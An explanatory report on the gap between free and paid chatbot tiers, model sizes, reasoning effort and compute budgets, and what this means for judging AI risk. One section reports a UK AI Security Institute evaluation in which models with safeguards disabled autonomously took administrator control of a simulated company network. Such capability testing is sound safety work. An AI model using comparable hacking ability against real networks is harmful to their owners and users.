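# Free and Paid Chatbot Tiers, Public Impressions of AI Capability, and Risk Assessment

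## What is the difference between a free chatbot and the strongest AI systems?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use it each week, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026). ChatGPT's main rivals are Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

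Most ChatGPT users use the free version, which is less capable than the strongest service OpenAI sells. It runs on a smaller model that usually does less reasoning before it replies, and it offers fewer tools with tighter limits on their use. AI companies also have models that they have not released to anyone outside the company.

### Models and the products built on them

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a developer has adjusted by training it on enormous amounts of text. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each possible next piece, called a token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word essay is roughly 2,000 tokens. Companies use tokens to measure input, output and cost.

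ChatGPT is a product that runs several models. OpenAI adds hidden instructions, a settings menu, tools, and safeguards around the model. The safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit harmful use. The public uses ChatGPT through a website or app, called the chat interface. Software developers mostly use the API, a programming connection through which their code sends text directly to a chosen model, and they pay by the token. Most outside testers also use the API.

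Developers usually release models in families of several sizes. A small model is fast and cheap to run, a flagship is slower and more capable, and a medium one sits between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, new in July 2026, consisted of Luna (small), Terra (medium) and Sol (flagship). Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* listed their API prices per million tokens as $1 for input and $6 for output for Luna, $2.50 and $15 for Terra, and $5 and $30 for Sol. In September OpenAI added a larger model, Astra, above Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* calls it "our most capable model". Astra is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not it has been released.

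Users pay for reasoning effort as well as model size. Before writing a reply, current models can generate text in which they try out steps and check them. Reasoning effort is the setting for how much of this text a model may generate. More effort takes longer and costs more, and it does not always help. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* warns that extra effort cannot make up for a missing file or an unclear instruction.

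The cost differences are large. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists the API prices of OpenAI's November models as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sol, and $8 and $40 for Astra. If Sol answers a question at once in 500 tokens, the output costs half a cent. If Astra first generates 20,000 tokens of working, which OpenAI bills as output, an answer of the same length costs 82 cents, about 160 times as much. A company that offers unlimited free chats to a billion people has an obvious reason to serve them the cheap version. The compute budget is the total that a user or tester allows for one task, measured in tokens, attempts, time or money.

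Tools are the other big addition. With the right software around it, a model can search the web, run program code, read files or operate a computer. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model calls a tool, the software feeds the result back in as new text, and the model continues, sometimes for hours. OpenAI's app has separate areas for these uses. Chat is for conversation, Work is an agent for longer office jobs, and Codex is an agent for programming.

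A brand name alone doesn't identify the AI that produced an answer. The answer comes from a configuration, which consists of the model, the reasoning effort, the tools, the compute budget and the safeguards. A person's access tier, the level of service available to them, determines which configurations they can use.

### What each ChatGPT plan includes

In the United States Go costs $8 a month and Plus $20, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. OpenAI now sells Pro at three prices: $100, $200 and $500. Companies buy Standard or Premium seats for their staff, and large organisations negotiate Enterprise contracts. In early December 2026 the range looked like this:

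| Plan | US price per month | Model in ordinary chat | Highest effort with that model | Astra in chat | Astra in Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | "Think" button | No | No |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna | "Think" button | No | No |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 | High | No | About 5–45 messages per five hours |
| Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6.2 | Extra High | 50 messages a week | Yes, no five-hour limit |
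| Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6.2 | Extra High | 200 messages a week | Yes, no five-hour limit |
| Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6.2 | Extra High | Largest Pro allowance | Yes, with a faster service |
| Business Standard | Per seat | GPT-6.2 | Extra High | 15 messages a month | About 5–45 messages per five hours |
| Business Premium | Per seat | GPT-6.2 | Extra High | 50 messages a week | Yes, no five-hour limit |

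Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* gives the weekly figures for Pro, which date from September, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* gives those for Business. Business users have a single allowance for Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so switching between the two doesn't give them more usage.

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which model free users get. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users from October 8. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), an AI-written article, reports the same from OpenAI's announcement and adds that the pricing page offered free users unlimited text chats with GPT-6. But in late November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* both still named GPT-5.6 Luna. These help pages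 are probably out of date on this point, because one describes GPT-5.6 Luna as "becoming the default", a change OpenAI announced in August in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Either way, free users have a Luna model, and Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Luna as the smallest of its family.

Free users can also search the web, upload files and images, analyse data and create pictures. Every feature except everyday text chat and search has a separate cap. The Think button gives Luna more time on a harder question but does not switch to a bigger model. A free user who opens Codex can get the medium-sized GPT-5.6 Terra there, which ordinary chat does not offer even to paying users.

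Paying customers had GPT-6 Sol in chat from October 7 until late November. On November 17 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in Work, Codex and the API. On November 23 it began rolling out a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ordinary chat to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026) notes that Free and Go users do not get it for now and that OpenAI has named no date. The free tier's model is therefore smaller and, for now, also a generation older. Some paying users do not consider the new model an improvement. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 complained that its replacement was worse.

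Free and paid chat used to differ mostly in how much people could use the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for everyone who logged in in June 2026. Free users could send it 10 messages every five hours before dropping to a weaker version, while Plus users could send 160 every three hours. Paid plans also had a longer context window, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. The limit was 16,000 tokens (about 12,000 words) on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro. In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited chat with a smaller model instead. This helped those who kept running into the message limit, but free users no longer get even ten messages with the model that Plus subscribers use by default.

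Access to the strongest systems can depend on approval and staged releases as well as price. OpenAI requires approval, under what it calls trusted access, to use its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind. A university lab that wins free seats under OpenAI's academic plan still needs that approval. Astra reached paying customers in stages. Notebookcheck links the staged release to Astra's cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's first at the level it calls Critical, while a spokesperson also pointed to a shortage of computing capacity for a very large model.

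### One name, several models

"GPT-6" can mean at least three models (Luna, Sol and Astra), but the menus make this hard to see. When GPT-6 arrived in paid chat, the model picker labelled Sol "GPT-6". Astra is listed in the same menu as "GPT-6 Pro". "Pro" is also the name of a subscription, but Business customers can use GPT-6 Pro without it.

Even the name "GPT-6 Sol" covers two versions. OpenAI released one for Work and Codex in September and another, tuned for everyday conversation, for chat in October. The highest version number isn't always the strongest option either. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra in Work and Codex but not in chat, so a Pro subscriber who selects GPT-6.2 in chat gets a Sol model and has to choose GPT-6 Pro to get an Astra model. Two people who have both used GPT-6 may have used systems whose running costs differ many times over.

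Anthropic and Google also sell several models under one brand, so "I asked Claude" or "I asked Gemini" doesn't identify the model any more than "I asked ChatGPT" does. Anthropic's small model is Claude Haiku. In July, its larger Claude Opus models cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens through the API, and Claude Fable 5 cost twice as much. Anthropic released a new, cheaper small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same day that GPT-6 came out in chat, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon the same week, according to 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026).

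### Who uses which version

About 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, which relays reporting by The Information. That implies about 45 million subscribers, close to the figure of about 50 million in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (June 2026). The number of weekly users has since grown to 1.2 billion. If the number of subscribers had not changed, the share would now be nearer 4%, but that number has probably grown too. Nick Turley, who heads ChatGPT at OpenAI, saw room to quadruple the number of paying users but still expected them to remain a minority.

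In the United States, the Bank of America Institute, which studies the bank's customer transactions, found that about 3% of households were paying for an AI service in February 2026, up roughly a tenth from a year earlier. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5% because it is a share of all households, including those that never use AI, and it covers any company's AI, not just OpenAI's. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said they used AI to research things they were curious about. With only about 3% of households paying, a great many people know AI only from a free account.

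Many employers and universities pay for AI accounts, which the household figure leaves out. More people have therefore used a paid product than buy one themselves, but these sources don't include an estimate of how many more.

Figures on the use of reasoning models are scarcer and older. In August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users. Even after that rise, most Plus users did not use one on a given day. OpenAI has since replaced the models and redesigned the controls, with a Think button for free users and a slider for subscribers. Its current guides to models and plans include no newer figures.

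A subscription gives access to stronger configurations, but the subscriber still has to choose them. A Plus subscriber who uses the ordinary chat window at the Instant setting gets a quick reply from a Sol model. To use Astra, they must switch to Work or Codex and select it. OpenAI estimates that Plus allows 5 to 45 Astra messages in five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 for GPT-6 Luna. Raising the effort setting in chat does not fully make up the difference, because OpenAI says Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort.

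On the $200 plan, a user who uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro messages is also switched automatically to GPT-5.6 at medium effort. This is an example of routing, the automatic choice of which model answers a request. Some of the most capable products never appear in a chat window. Since late September, OpenAI has offered some Pro and Business Premium customers "dots", agents that run on Astra, have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations.

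### Why the difference matters for risk

The free chatbot and the strongest systems carry different risks. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and people who know only the free chatbot have no direct experience of the abilities that earned it that rating. In the system card for the October release, OpenAI's report on safety tests and risk ratings, GPT-6 Luna did worse than its predecessor on deliberately hard tests about self-harm and on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. OpenAI judged the failures mostly minor and thought its reliance test was too sensitive. But Luna has the largest audience, and testing Astra would not have revealed these results.

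That leaves two questions. How large is the gap between the AI that most people use and the strongest AI in use, and how much do the model, the reasoning effort, the tools and the budget each contribute to it? Which configuration do people have to test to judge how dangerous an AI system is?

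## How much better is the stronger model at the same task?

The stronger model is often only slightly better on everyday questions, but it can finish long or unusually hard jobs that the weaker one never finishes. A controlled comparison would give both models the same task, tools, budget and safeguards. Few published comparisons do this, but tests of large and small models from the same family come fairly close because the developer released them together.

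### Why free users get a small model

A larger model uses more internal numbers to compute each token, so each token takes more computing, and API prices roughly reflect this. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million output tokens and GPT-6 Sol at $10. GPT-6 Astra launched at $50. The same reply costs 20 times as much from Sol as from Luna, and 100 times as much from Astra.

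If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked ten questions a week and got 500 tokens per answer, the total would be 6 trillion tokens a week. At API prices, those tokens would cost $3 million from Luna, $60 million from Sol and $300 million from Astra. Over a year, Astra would cost almost $16 billion, mostly to serve people who pay nothing. Ten questions is an invented number, and API prices aren't the same as OpenAI's own costs.

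Small models are also getting cheaper quickly. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $6 per million output tokens when it came out in July. By late September it cost $1.20, and its successor cost less than half that. Competition is probably part of the reason. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic set Claude Haiku 5.5's price at a tenth of its predecessor's, and that GPT-6 Luna ranked behind both Haiku 5.5 and a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in an overall comparison.

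OpenAI aims Luna at well-defined, high-volume jobs such as summarising documents, extracting information and answering simple questions. It recommends Astra for complicated projects and harder problems in science and mathematics.

### How developers make small models

A common method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the "student") to imitate the outputs of a large one (the "teacher"). In the simplest version, the teacher answers many prompts and the student trains on the answers. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 97% and Sydney 2%. The student learns more from each example this way, because ordinary text shows only that the next word was Canberra, while the probabilities also show that Sydney is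 a plausible mistake and "banana" isn't.

OpenAI has not described its training methods in much detail. Its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says the company trained both models "with similar methods" to Astra's, which leaves open whether distillation was one of them.

Whatever the method, a small model has less room to store what it learns, and training tends to fill that room with common patterns because it adjusts the model to lower its average error over all the examples. If 99 examples in 100 are everyday requests and one is research mathematics, cutting the error rate on everyday requests by one percentage point lowers the average as much as cutting the rate on mathematics by 99 points. Training therefore favors the everyday requests unless the developer gives the rare examples more weight.

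Developers do this for skills they care about, so a small model can be surprisingly good at something difficult. Programming is the obvious candidate, since it is one of the main things AI companies sell.

### Everyday questions

In August OpenAI published an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. GPT-5.6 Luna, the new free model, gave about 62% fewer answers containing any factual mistake than GPT-5.5 Instant, the older default. GPT-5.6 Sol, the paid model, gave 68% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant.

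OpenAI gave no underlying error rate, so turning its percentages into error counts requires an assumed starting rate. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 10 of every 100 answers, Luna would make errors in 3.8 and Sol in 3.2. Upgrading to Luna would then spare a user about six faulty answers per 100, and paying for Sol would spare about one more per 170. If GPT-5.5 Instant made errors in 30 of every 100 answers, the figures would be 11.4 for Luna and 9.6 for Sol. Sol's error rate is about 16% lower than Luna's whatever the starting rate.

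So in this test, moving to a newer generation mattered far more than moving to a larger model. Some caution is needed because the company selling both models ran the test. It also didn't publish the number of prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between 62% and 68% is more than chance. A wrong date and a dangerous drug dose also each count as one faulty answer. But a small gap is plausible, since Sol scored 60.5% and Luna 55.7% on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to health professionals' requests.

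Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, compared free and paid models on style rather than accuracy. Scherr used the API to generate 1,320 simulated health conversations on 11 topics, such as diabetes and fitness, with three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, which free users had until February 2026; GPT-5.2-chat, the ordinary ChatGPT model in March; and GPT-5.2-thinking, which required a subscription. Half of the prompts mentioned a social media influencer.

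| Model | Access | Average length | Reading ease (higher is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free until February 2026 | 227 words | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Free in March 2026 | 305 words | 41.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paid | 423 words | 42.8 |

Nearly all the gain in readability came with the newer generation, which free users also received. Paying users got another 118 words per answer, at almost the same reading difficulty. American health authorities recommend a readability score of about 60 to 80 for patient material, and all three averages fall well short. Scherr writes that no answer met this standard, though the highest score in the data, 70.2, seems to be within the range.

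The paid model's answers were also the least warm in tone, and an automatic classifier gave them the highest scores for bias. The bias finding is weak, because the choice of model accounted for only about 3% to 4% of the variation in the scores, and Scherr cautions that the scores don't confirm actual bias. Scores for the six supposed kinds of bias, from religious bias to "length bias", rose and fell together so closely that the classifier was very unlikely to be measuring six different things.

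The audit shows that a person comparing the two models on an ordinary health question would mostly notice that one answer was longer. It can't show which model gave better health advice, because it didn't check the facts. It also can't separate the effect of the model from that of thinking time, since the paid model does more reasoning before it answers.

### Small and flagship models in the same family

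The models' scores differ more on harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results for all three model sizes, from the flagship, Sol, to the smallest, Luna, which cost a fifth as much per token at launch. The last column below shows Luna's score as a share of Sol's.

| Test | Task | Sol | Terra | Luna | Luna as share of Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 98% |
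| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 97% |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 90.4% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 92% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 62.6% | 50.2% | 45.6% | 73% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 68.3% | 58.5% | 70% |
| ExploitBench | Turning software flaws into attacks | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 45% |
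| GeneBench Pro | Long analyses of genetic data | 28.7% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 38% |

Sol and Luna may be less interchangeable than they look in the top rows. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions that was very hard for AI a few years ago. Sol now gets about 11 wrong and Luna about 15. Both make so few mistakes that the test can't reveal much difference between them, even if one exists.

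That explanation doesn't work for SWE-Bench Pro, where all three models are far below 100% and within two points of each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80% on the same test, so for that kind of programming, a customer would have gained much more by switching to Anthropic than by moving from Luna to Sol. Intensive training in programming may have kept Luna so close to the other two models, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

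The lower rows cover long or specialised work, and the differences there are large. Luna scored 17 points less than Sol at operating a computer, and less than half of Sol's score on ExploitBench, for which OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards. In a test of finding the right item among eight similar ones in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Sol scored 91.5%, Terra 89.6% and Luna only 41.3%. Few people paste text as long as several novels into a chatbot, so few free users would run into this weakness.

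These are OpenAI's own results from July, and GPT-6 has since replaced much of the family. They remain useful because they compare three model sizes from one generation on the same tests.

### The simulated company network

The most extreme recent difference between OpenAI models comes from a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

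Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended security practices and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, had no weak path planted for a model to find. The goal was to gain administrator control of the research part of the network without human help.

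*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions were favourable to the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

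- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them.
- Security software protected the machines automatically, but no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They could skip the step of breaking into the outward-facing machines.
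- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation.
- The machines had security updates only from before September 2026.

The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. This makes it unlike most companies' networks, though not necessarily easier to attack, since old equipment and careless users often help intruders. The models also had only one narrow goal, and didn't have to steal anything or stay hidden afterwards. But AISI thinks better agent software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results.

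So the test doesn't show that Astra could break into a well-defended company that is watching for intruders. It is stronger evidence of how the two models compare, because AISI also disabled Sol's safeguards and Sol presumably had the same accidental head start, yet Sol failed every time.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also a paid model, and was OpenAI's flagship until September. The test therefore compares one paid model with two stronger ones, and the gap between the free model and Astra is presumably larger. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only those three models, so there is no direct result for any version of Luna. Given its ExploitBench score, GPT-5.6 Luna would almost certainly have failed too. GPT-6 Luna's result is harder to predict because it belongs to a newer generation.

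Astra is both larger and newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of generation. Testing GPT-6.1 Sol, an update that OpenAI released in late September, would help to separate them. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the update came within one point of Astra on the Intelligence Index, a broad average of many tests, and cost $0.72 per task against Astra's $3.26. If GPT-6.1 Sol also solved Zero Energy, Astra's success would be mostly due to newer training methods rather than its size.

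### How a modest difference becomes all or nothing

Few people would have predicted the network result from general test scores. At Astra's launch, OpenAI listed it at 61.2 on the Intelligence Index and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9. Figures that Artificial Analysis published later that month imply a gap of about six points, probably because the index had changed. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 and Sol 162 on another broad index, from the research group Epoch AI.

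The size of the improvement varies by test, which an average doesn't show. Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on GPQA Diamond (96.0% against 94.6%) and on LifeSciBench, a biology test (60.3% against 59.9%). But on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing work, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%.

Hacking was one of the areas where the stronger model did much better. The security company Irregular tested both models on tasks of graded difficulty, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "elite". Below that level, the weaker model already succeeded sometimes and the stronger one still failed often.

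The rest comes from the kind of task. A break-in is a chain of steps, and the attacker fails if any necessary step fails. If a task has n steps and a model gets through each with probability p, its chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps:

| Chance of getting through each step | Chance of finishing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
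| 99% | 82% |

On a single question, a model that is right 99% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that is right 90% of the time, but the stronger model is almost seven times as likely to complete a 20-step task without an error.

Real agents can also try again after a failed attempt, which sharpens the contrast. Suppose a model gets ten tries at each of the 20 steps. If each try has a 20% chance of working, the model gets past a given step 89% of the time and completes the whole task about 10% of the time. Doubling the chance to 40% raises its success rate to 99.4% on each step and 89% on the whole task.

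This calculation unrealistically assumes that every try is independent. If a model lacks an idea that one step requires, it may fail there on every try, however good it is at the other 19, and so never complete the task. A slightly better model that has the idea could succeed nearly every time. If Zero Energy contained a step like that for Sol, it would explain why Sol failed on every try and the stronger model succeeded on every one, but the published totals can't confirm this.

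A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs can still fail at the task. One with a true success rate of 78% would get that score about one time in twenty.

A task of this kind gives little warning before a model can do it, because a model that gets stuck just before the end scores zero, the same as one that gets stuck at the beginning. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models had solved the hardest network AISI had built, each the first time AISI tested it on that network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

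## How much do more thinking time and a larger budget add?

More computing can greatly raise a model's score on hard problems with checkable answers, but it adds almost nothing on some other tasks. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest. The effort setting can therefore matter more than the choice between two flagship models, since the scores of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, differ by only about six points when both run at full effort.

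A user or tester can use extra computing power for longer reasoning, several attempts at the same question, or a single run that lasts for hours.

### Longer reasoning

A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token. If it has to answer at once, it must solve the problem within the calculation for the first few tokens. If it writes out its working first, each line becomes part of the input for the next, so it can build on intermediate results. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, and add them to get 4,042.

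The returns shrink as the effort rises. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra High | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Raising effort from low to medium adds nine points and uses less than twice as many tokens. Raising it from medium to max adds only five more points, but uses about three times as many tokens and takes three times as long.

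Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gains less from extra effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, while its token use increased 11-fold. Going from 65 to 66 raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. These scores aren't comparable with Astra's in the table because they come from an earlier version of the index. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 53.

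More effort also improves results on long office projects. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Briefcase, in which models work on projects with many linked tasks and thousands of files, and rates the results on a scale like the one for chess players. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 got a rating of 1470 at medium effort and 1720 at max. On such a scale, a 250-point lead means winning about four comparisons in five. Some of the extra computing went into taking more steps rather than thinking longer about each one. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Opus 5 took an average of 76 turns per task at high effort and 103 at max.

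### Several attempts with a vote

Software picks each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. One way to use this variation is to ask many times and keep the most common answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The most common answer in 25 independent attempts will be right about 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the most common answer will be right only about 15% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

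When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it comes up more often than any single wrong answer. Voting can therefore make a model more reliable on questions that it usually gets right. But if the model finds the right answer once in twenty tries and makes the same mistake five times, the right answer loses.

OpenAI has sold parallel reasoning as a product. Technical notes by bayesiansapien (2026) describe GPT-5.5 Pro as a version of GPT-5.5 that uses parallel computing. It cost $180 per million output tokens, six times as much as the standard version. A developer can combine parallel attempts by taking a vote or by having a model compare them and choose the best.

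### Several attempts with a checker

If someone can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, a single success is enough, however rare it is. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table gives the result for a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts and for one that succeeds on 0.5%.

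| Attempts | p = 5% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 39% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 92% |

A tester who runs the first model once will probably record a failure, while someone who can pay for a hundred attempts will almost certainly get a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 20 when p is 5%. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a hacking attempt capped at 50 million tokens at around $10, so 20 attempts would cost about $200.

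As with the 20-step task, the weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent. Two models might each solve 5% of the questions on a test. If the first has a 5% chance on every question, it would solve nearly all of them with 100 attempts at each. If the second always solves the same 5% and never the rest, it would still score 5% after 100 attempts.

Repeated runs help real models, but less than they would if success were equally likely on every problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five hard tests with unusually large budgets. For one test, a set of 12 FrontierMath problems, their figures imply that a single run of up to 1 million tokens solved a problem about half the time, averaged across the models. If ten such runs were independent and equally likely to succeed on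 every problem, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. The actual figure was about 65%, because the models kept failing on the same problems.

For extra attempts to be useful, someone also has to recognise the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit one answer after another to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. The extra submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when software told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without that feedback. Even the 9 points overstate the benefit to a user who can't tell which answer is right, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was right.

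The same problem affects medical advice. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, an attempt counted as a success if it scored above the median of all attempts. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, the largest gain on any of the five tests. But this assumes that someone picks the best of the ten, and a patient usually can't. Models also often gave a good answer first and then a worse one, so the last answer isn't a safe choice either. In a small pilot, a language model choosing among the answers recovered much of the loss on some of the tests.

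This is why extra attempts are most useful in mathematics, programming and security. Software can check a formal proof line by line or run a new program against a set of tests. An attacker who tries a stolen password finds out immediately whether it works. Nobody can check a legal argument or a business plan so quickly, so a user who generates a hundred drafts may have to read them all.

### Long runs

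Some jobs are too long to finish in a short attempt, no matter how many attempts are made. An agent with a large budget can explore, back out of dead ends and use what it has learned. When the history outgrows the model's context window, the software replaces the older part with a summary and the run continues.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs for a hacking or programming task rise with the time a skilled person would need, though this varies a lot. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. On this evidence, ten attempts of 3 million tokens each would all fail, despite using the same total. AISI also cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens on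 work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

Newer models tend to gain less from splitting a budget into separate attempts. On the FrontierMath problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run on the same total budget. There were only 12 problems, so any one model's result could easily be due to chance. But the gain from splitting was also smaller for newer models on the other four tests.

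Long runs cost less than one would expect from their token counts. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens per attempt, one commentator estimated the cost at $12,500 per attempt. Crosley explains in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this estimate prices every token as output, at $125 per million. AISI later reported that a run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4 models. Mythos Preview's prices were about five times Opus prices, so the same run might have cost around $400 with Mythos Preview.

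The estimate was so far off because most of the tokens in a long run are input. The software sends the history back to the model at every step, and developers give a large discount on text the model has already processed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists 28.3 billion input tokens for that model's run through the index and 275 million output tokens, about 1% as many. Fable 5.2 got the top score, 65, in that run, but it was still expensive at $26.54 per task, and each task took 44 minutes.

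### How scores rise with the budget

In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, with a gain of just over five points each. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens.

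This pattern probably occurs because a test contains tasks of many different lengths, and each increase in the budget lets models complete a few more of them. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

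McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests typically allow with much larger ones. Where typical budgets vary, the table uses the top of the range. Its last column is the gain divided by the number of times the budget doubled.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
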